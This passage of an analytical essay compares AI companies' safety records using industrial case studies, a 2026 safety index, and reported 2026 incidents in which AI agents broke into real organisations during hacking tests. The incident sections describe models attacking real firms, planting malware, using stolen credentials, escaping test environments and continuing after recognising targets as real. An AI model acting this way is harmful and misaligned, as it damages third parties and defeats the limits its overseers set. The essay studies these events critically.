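Tasi, Keswani and Bozic (2019) compared the 115 largest American hospitals and again found higher quality ratings at those run by doctors, with no difference in profit margins. This supports Goodall's result but has the same weakness. Janke, Propper and Sadun (2019) used a stronger method, following chief executives as they moved between English public hospitals. They found little evidence that individual executives changed a hospital's results on measures that included patient deaths. English hospital executives work under tight government control, so they may have had less room to make a difference than American ones.

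### An engineer at Boeing

Technical expertise did not prevent two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft from crashing, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive at the time, was an aerospace engineer who had joined Boeing as an intern in 1985. Boeing had launched the MAX under James McNerney, a business school graduate from outside the company, four years before Muilenburg took over. Boeing was in a hurry because Airbus had started selling a more fuel-efficient rival, and Boeing wanted an aircraft that pilots could fly without expensive new training. Muilenburg inherited the aircraft and much of the pressure, but Boeing made MCAS more powerful after he became chief executive, and he kept the MAX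 flying after the first crash.

In a 2020 report on its investigation, a committee of the US House of Representatives blamed pressure to meet costs and schedules, bad technical assumptions, concealment, and a regulator that had handed too much of its work to Boeing's own employees. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents who did this work said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% feared the consequences of reporting it. An engineer leading the company could have understood their concerns, but only if those concerns reached him.

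Shareholders sued Boeing's directors, alleging that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the board had no regular way of hearing about it. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed the central claim to proceed, and the case settled for $237.5 million before the allegations were tested at trial. A safety committee isn't enough by itself, since OpenAI had one before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

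### Safety first at Alcoa

Paul O'Neill of Alcoa, the aluminium producer, is the usual example of a leader who made a company safer because he wanted to. He became chief executive in 1987 and told investors that his first goal was to eliminate injuries. Cohn and colleagues date Alcoa's reorganisation around safety to the 1970s, which is too early for O'Neill to have led it, but they show how detailed the changes were. After a forklift killed an employee, for example, Alcoa limited forklifts to four miles an hour on its production floors.

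By Alcoa's own figures, injuries that caused at least one lost day of work fell from 1.86 per 100 employees in 1987 to about 0.2 by 2000, a drop of nearly 90%. Workplaces generally were getting safer, so O'Neill can't take credit for all of it. Cohn and colleagues found that the national injury rate fell by about a quarter of a percentage point a year over the long run, and was still 5.3 per 100 full-time workers in 2002. This implies a national drop of roughly 40% between 1987 and 2000. The two rates count different kinds of injury, but Alcoa's percentage drop was still far larger.

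Alcoa had also been safer than average before O'Neill arrived, and it is only one company. Writers tell its story because it turned out well. A fair test would cover every chief executive who announced that safety came first, including those whose companies' injury rates did not change.

O'Neill's handling of bad news is more instructive than his speech to investors. In *The Power of Habit* (2012), Charles Duhigg describes how fumes made workers ill at an Alcoa plant in Mexico. The plant's managers dealt with the problem, but the executive in charge did not report it to headquarters. O'Neill dismissed him, although he was successful and well liked. Employees could see that hiding an accident would hurt their careers more than having one, whereas many employees at Boeing evidently believed that hiding problems was safer for their careers.

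O'Neill expected safety improvements to help production too, because a process that injures people often also wastes metal or breaks down. AI leaders may not have this advantage. Some AI safety work also improves the product, since customers don't want agents that ignore instructions. But most customers don't reward a company for delaying a model to check whether it can help make a weapon.

### What carries over to AI

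Caskey and Ozel's findings apply fairly directly to AI companies. Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and now Anthropic all have listed shares and report quarterly results. Testing a model, like training factory workers, takes time and money, and a company can cut the testing short without anyone outside noticing. Special voting shares protect some of these leaders from dismissal, but they don't stop the share price from falling or employees from watching it.

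AI companies mostly lack the things that weakened the pressure in other industries. Few AI researchers belong to a union, and catastrophic harm may be impossible to insure. Government customers could reward caution, as they do when they turn away contractors with poor injury records, but the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for keeping two limits on the use of its models.

AI also resembles nursing homes more than factories in who gets hurt. The women Grok undressed in photographs were not xAI's employees and often not its customers, and Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI tested its agents. AI customers are better placed than nursing home patients because they can judge whether a model writes good software and switch if it doesn't. But they can't tell whether it would help a stranger build a weapon, and they wouldn't suffer most of the harm if it did.

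Counting accidents is the hardest part of this research to apply to AI companies. When workplaces average about 30 injuries a year, researchers can detect a 12% change by studying a few hundred of them. If one AI developer had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another had a 2% chance, the second would be twice as dangerous, but there would be an 86% chance that neither caused one in five years, leaving their records looking identical.

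Counting smaller accidents doesn't solve this, because they can have different causes from large ones. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180 others. Cohn and colleagues note that managers under pressure to cut costs had dropped a replacement pressure valve from draft budgets in each of the two previous years. BP's rate of everyday injuries had been falling, and an independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker later found that the company had mistaken this for evidence that the refinery itself was safe. An AI developer could make the same mistake if its chatbot gave fewer offensive answers every year while its models became better at escaping control.

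Researchers can still measure what companies do before a disaster. Gupta and colleagues counted nursing hours as well as deaths, and the hours started falling right after the buyouts. The equivalents for an AI developer would be the number of people testing for dangerous abilities, how long they get before each release, and how often their warnings stop something. Outsiders would need to check these figures, which would also have to cover more than one kind of work. A nursing home owner who knows that regulators count only registered nurses can hire more of them and cut everyone else.

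## The cases side by side: grades, incidents and broken promises

Outsiders rely on ratings to compare AI companies' safety because they have no reliable figures on how many people test each company's models or how often testers' warnings stop a release. Researchers compile these ratings from company policies, test results, surveys and press reports. One of the broadest is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, whose Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

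### How the index works

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, which range from tests of hacking ability to whistleblower policies. They grouped the indicators into six areas. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each area, counting an A as 4 points, a C as 2 and an F as 0. It then averaged the six area scores to get an overall score.

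| Company | Score | Overall grade | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C- | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The governance grade covers a company's legal structure and how it treats employees who report problems. The existential safety grade covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and research that might help. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek are Chinese, and Mistral is French.

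Judging only by what the leaders said they cared about, a reader could have predicted Anthropic's first place but would probably have wrongly ranked xAI, whose founder fears AI, well above Meta.

xAI did rank above Meta in the previous edition, from December 2025, but by summer it had fallen from fourth to seventh while Meta rose to fourth. The Future of Life Institute had given Anthropic the best score in every area in December, but OpenAI overtook it in risk assessment.

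Some of this movement may come from changes in the index. The institute added two indicators for the summer edition, one on serious incidents and one on military work. The first was bound to lower xAI's score after Grok produced sexualised images. For the first time, xAI also did not answer the institute's survey.

### Problems with the index

Companies can raise their scores on the index by publishing information. Ten of its 37 indicators measure information sharing, including one for whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Two others come close to measuring the leader's stated priority. One is whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, and the other is whether the company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Using those two to show that worried leaders run safer companies would be circular.

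All of these indicators belong to the information-sharing area. Without that area, the other five letter grades average 2.40 for Anthropic, 1.98 for OpenAI, 1.80 for Google DeepMind, 1.00 for Meta and 0.34 for xAI. The order doesn't change, and Anthropic still leads OpenAI by about 0.4.

That is only a partial test, because reviewers also used published material to grade the other areas, and a company can lose credit in those areas for being frank. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its outside testing related to its own use of new models. It admitted that testers finished only after staff were already using a model widely, and the institute told it to do its checks earlier. Other companies may have worked in the same order without admitting it.

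Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several prominent reviewers on its panel share that concern. Marking every company harshly would not change the ranking, but the reviewers might be more generous to companies whose staff think as they do. Any favouritism was limited, though, since they gave Anthropic only a D+ for existential safety.

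Mistral objected for a different reason, telling Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, which lets customers add whatever safeguards they need. This may be a fair complaint about some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a safety framework.

The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume they are truthful. OpenAI led in risk assessment, and the reviewers were right that it tested for a wide range of dangers, but they had no way of knowing that the testing itself had become dangerous. When they received their evidence on 3 June, an OpenAI team had already seen an agent using a forbidden message board during testing.

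It is also unclear how much weight a small gap deserves, because the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. Outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers mostly agreed that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI or were sharply divided. The gap between Anthropic and xAI is about two whole letter grades, too large to dismiss for this reason.

### Two other scorecards

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, most of them based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, and Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, came last with 8%. The median was 18%.

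A company that adopted the best practice among the 12 companies on every criterion would have scored 54%. This weakens the excuse that competition makes better policies impossible, because at least one competitor had already adopted each practice. The excuse still has some force, since adopting all of them at once would cost more than adopting a few.

The companies tended to be weak in the same areas. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was zero, although Anthropic scored 75%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audits.

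These results support the institute's ranking less than they seem to. Stelling and colleagues did the work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that also supplied criteria and evidence for the institute's grades on safety frameworks. The study measured what companies had written rather than what they did, and the researchers finished it before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

A third group of researchers ranked a different company, OpenAI, first. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the American government in 2023. OpenAI scored 83%, and the average was 52%, or 54% in another version of the paper.

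OpenAI could come first in that study despite having broken its promise of computing power to the superalignment team, because that promise wasn't one of the eight. Any score for promise-keeping depends on which promises the researchers include and on what outsiders can see. The companies averaged only 17% on protecting their models' weights from theft, but a company with excellent security has a good reason not to describe it. The institute left this kind of security out of its index because companies rarely disclose it.

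### What Anthropic found when it searched

Incidents are a more factual measure than grades, which are opinions, but a break-in is counted only if somebody discovers it.

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, six led to break-ins at three real organisations. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three before publishing, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

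In each test, Claude had to find secret information on a fictional company's computers. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database of customer or business records. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to a public software library. Fifteen real systems ran the program within about an hour, and Mythos 5 used stolen credentials to get further into a security company's network.

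The search missed a fourth incident, from January. Staff found it in August while collecting records for METR, which was going to investigate. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Anthropic also withdrew part of its first explanation. In July, it blamed the incidents mainly on the faulty setup and accepted Claude's stated belief that everything was a simulation. By September, its researchers thought Claude had read the evidence in a biased way that let it continue the task, and had been reckless about possible harm. Mythos 5 worried them most, because it continued the task in most of their experiments even when they made the signs that it was acting in the real world clearer.

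This correction is unusually candid, and a company that cared only about its image would be very unlikely to publish it two months before a stock market listing. But Anthropic's ordinary precautions had failed. Nobody was watching the tests closely enough to notice a break-in as it happened, and the January incident went undiscovered for about seven months. Anthropic started looking only because OpenAI had been caught out, and it found the last case only because METR was coming.

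### The same fault at three companies

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, a company that runs hacking exercises for several AI developers. Google and Meta also had break-ins in Irregular's tests. The News reported that an Irregular spokesperson called Meta's case the "exact same" problem Anthropic had disclosed. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, got out by finding and exploiting an unknown flaw.

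| Company | What its models entered | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face and several other services | OpenAI announced it on 21 July, a day after making the connection |
| Anthropic | Real organisations' systems, in four incidents | Anthropic announced three on 30 July and the fourth in September |
| Meta | One company | The Information reported it on 6 August, and Meta confirmed it |
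| Google | Three companies | The Wall Street Journal reported it in September, and Google confirmed it |

Since the fault was in an outside company's tests, such a break-in is weak evidence about a developer's leader, and the developer's response is more useful. Anthropic told the public six days after finding its first three cases. The press reported Meta's case a day after Meta launched its new coding agent, before the company had made any announcement. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* that Meta then promised a full account.

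Google was the slowest to disclose its incidents publicly. Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Irregular had told the affected developers in late July, while Google confirmed its incidents on 18 September. Before the incidents became public, Google contacted the three companies whose systems its Gemini model had entered.

Gemini may have behaved better than Claude. Google told reporters that the model stopped in all three cases once it identified the targets as real, whereas Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company after identifying it as real. But Google hasn't said which Gemini model was involved, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests, and Google kept it quiet* (2026). Anthropic published a record of its worst case, which other researchers can check.

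### Why a low count may mean little

Anthropic knew of no break-ins by its models on 22 July and of four by the end of August. The known count rose because the company had looked for them, not because its models had become more dangerous in those weeks.

xAI isn't known to have reported a break-in of this kind, and outsiders can't tell whether that is because it had none or because it never searched. A smaller developer might not be able to afford a search like Anthropic's. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* pointed out that legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it. A company that never looks can therefore report nothing and still comply.

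Companies that look for incidents can expect trouble when they disclose them. In August, 29 members of Congress wrote to OpenAI and 22 to Anthropic, demanding details of incidents the companies had disclosed, according to The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). Congress couldn't ask Google about incidents it hadn't yet made public. The lawmakers were doing their job, but a chief executive at another company could reasonably conclude that looking for incidents was a mistake.

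Outside testing also affects the incident count. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found in its own testing of Mythos 5. A developer that gives outsiders less access to its models will have fewer incidents found this way.

A common test would compare companies more fairly than a count of incidents. After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulation of the Mythos 5 case and ran several models through it. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. If an independent evaluator ran every company's models through the same simulation, the results wouldn't depend on how hard each company had looked for problems. They might still understate the risk, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave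 differently in the real world.

### Two developers with less need for revenue

Commercial pressure is a common excuse for cutting corners, so developers that started with little of it are a useful comparison. Ilya Sutskever, who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The company said its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would sell nothing before then, which its founders argued would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure. The company raised $1 billion within three months.

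Safe Superintelligence combines a strong stated priority on safety with low commercial pressure, so in theory it should be the most careful developer. But outsiders have almost nothing to check, because a company without products never has to decide whether to delay a launch or refuse a customer. The Future of Life Institute doesn't rate it because the institute's index concentrates on companies that have released highly capable models. Sutskever's investors will also want a return eventually, and nobody knows how he would respond if they became impatient.

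DeepSeek is a more informative case because it has released several powerful models. Liang Wenfeng, who made his money running a Chinese hedge fund, founded it in 2023 and used the fund to pay for its early research. He therefore had unusual freedom to spend time on safety. In early interviews he talked mostly about research and sharing models openly.

DeepSeek has no published safety framework, and its overall grade fell from a D to an F between the two editions of the index. The institute's reviewers saw little sign that it was preparing for extreme risks. Freedom from investors evidently doesn't make a leader with other priorities cautious, as was also the case at xAI.

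The comparison is a little unfair to DeepSeek. The institute explains that Chinese companies are bound by rules on matters such as security assessments and labelling AI-generated content, and have less of a tradition of publishing voluntary promises. DeepSeek may do more testing than it discloses. But China has no binding national rules on the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks cover, so its laws don't replace voluntary promises about those risks.

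### Where the companies differ and where they don't

The next table compares the cases. The entries for priority, control and pressure are rough judgements, and the last column includes only harms that have become public.

| Company | Stated priority | Leader's control | Commercial pressure | Policies | Conduct | Known or alleged harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Safety | Substantial, but shared | High | Most detailed framework, without the old promise to pause | Refused the Pentagon's terms, withheld Mythos Preview, searched its own tests | Break-ins during tests |
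| OpenAI | Safety and growth | Limited in law, greater in practice | High | Detailed framework, but leaders can overrule the safety advisers | Gave its safety team less computing than promised, disclosed the Hugging Face attack | Break-ins during tests, lawsuits over users' suicides |
| Google DeepMind | Safety and science | Low | Indirect | Detailed framework, but no more weapons pledge | Strong research, late safety report, Pentagon contract | Break-ins during tests, lawsuits over self-harm |
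| Meta | Growth | Nearly complete | Medium | Much fuller framework since April 2026 | Better testing of new models, loose rules for chatbots talking to children | A break-in during tests, harm to children on its social networks |
| xAI | Warnings and growth | Nearly complete | Medium | Numerical limits, later removed | Released Grok 4 without a safety report, kept a tiny safety team | Sexualised images of real people |
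| Safe Superintelligence | Safety | Unclear | Low at first | Not rated | Chose to sell no early products | None known |
| DeepSeek | Research | Founder in charge | Low at first | No published framework | Did not answer the institute's survey | Little public information |

The biggest differences are in openness. Of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic publishes both the standing instructions it gives its models and a full description of how they should behave. OpenAI publishes the description, xAI publishes some of the instructions, and the other six publish neither. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published their whistleblower policies.

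Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got slightly better grades for existential safety because they had done more relevant research and supported more outside researchers. The reviewers didn't think any of the three had an explicit strategy.

Anthropic is the only one of these companies known to have rejected the Pentagon's terms despite the government's threat to punish it.

The companies look much more alike when safety would mean falling behind competitors. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause even if others don't. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Another noted that OpenAI's framework also lets it adjust its requirements based on what competitors do.

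Three of the four have since expressed support for a joint pause, but the institute found their proposals vague. They didn't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

The pattern is similar for military work. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once prohibited it, and all four dropped their bans between 2024 and 2026. The reviewers criticised Anthropic's military work even though the company had kept its two limits.

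No company had a good plan for extreme risks. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". The reviewers also questioned some of the main research the leading laboratories rely on, such as studying a model's internal workings for signs of danger. They objected that finding a danger doesn't prevent it.

All five big American developers have also broken or withdrawn at least one safety promise, including OpenAI's promise of computing power for its superalignment team and the pledge of openness xAI made in Seoul. British lawmakers called Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro "a troubling breach of trust", according to Fortune (2025).

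They did this in different ways. Anthropic published a long explanation that gave its critics plenty of material, whereas the public learned about OpenAI's missing computing power from people who had worked there. Stelling and colleagues argue that when companies change their frameworks without explaining why, outsiders can't distinguish a sensible update from a weaker promise. An explanation lets people judge the reasons for a change, though it doesn't restore the promise.

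### How the three explanations hold up

The idea that leaders' priorities determine safety fits the top of the ranking. Anthropic has the best record on openness and the costliest known refusal, and Amodei's concern for safety came before both. The idea doesn't fit xAI, and it can't easily explain the changes between December and June. In that period all five companies kept the same leaders, with much the same stated priorities, yet Meta's grade rose while OpenAI's and xAI's fell.

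Management researchers would expect leaders to matter most where they have the most freedom to act. The scores offer slight support for this. Meta and xAI, whose founders have nearly complete control, are 0.67 points apart, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, where control is shared or limited, are all within 0.65 points of one another. The two founders may well have made a large difference to their companies. But the founder who feared AI got the worse result, which suggests that a leader's daily actions matter more than his fears.

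I'd treat that comparison as no more than suggestive.

It rests on five companies, and one survey response from xAI might have narrowed the gap.

Governance structure explains less of the ranking. Anthropic has the best governance grade, but its trust isn't known to have blocked anything, so the grade mostly reflects what the trust could do and how the company treats whistleblowers. OpenAI's safety committee has asked for delays at least twice, yet OpenAI scores lower. In 2026, an outsider with access to the evidence seems to have helped more. METR's upcoming investigation led Anthropic to find its fourth break-in.

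Competition best explains why the companies resemble each other. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that each company can slow itself but not its rivals, so all of them go faster than any of them thinks is wise, whoever is in charge. This explains the dropped pauses very well but the refusals and the differences in openness poorly, because Anthropic faced the same rivals as Google and still told the public about its break-ins seven weeks earlier.

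The evidence on whether law makes AI companies safer is mixed. Meta and xAI were subject to the same Californian law but had opposite results. Mistral came last, although it is based in the European Union, which has some of the strictest AI rules in the world. A law can require a company to write a plan, but in June 2026 regulators had barely begun to test whether the plans were any good.
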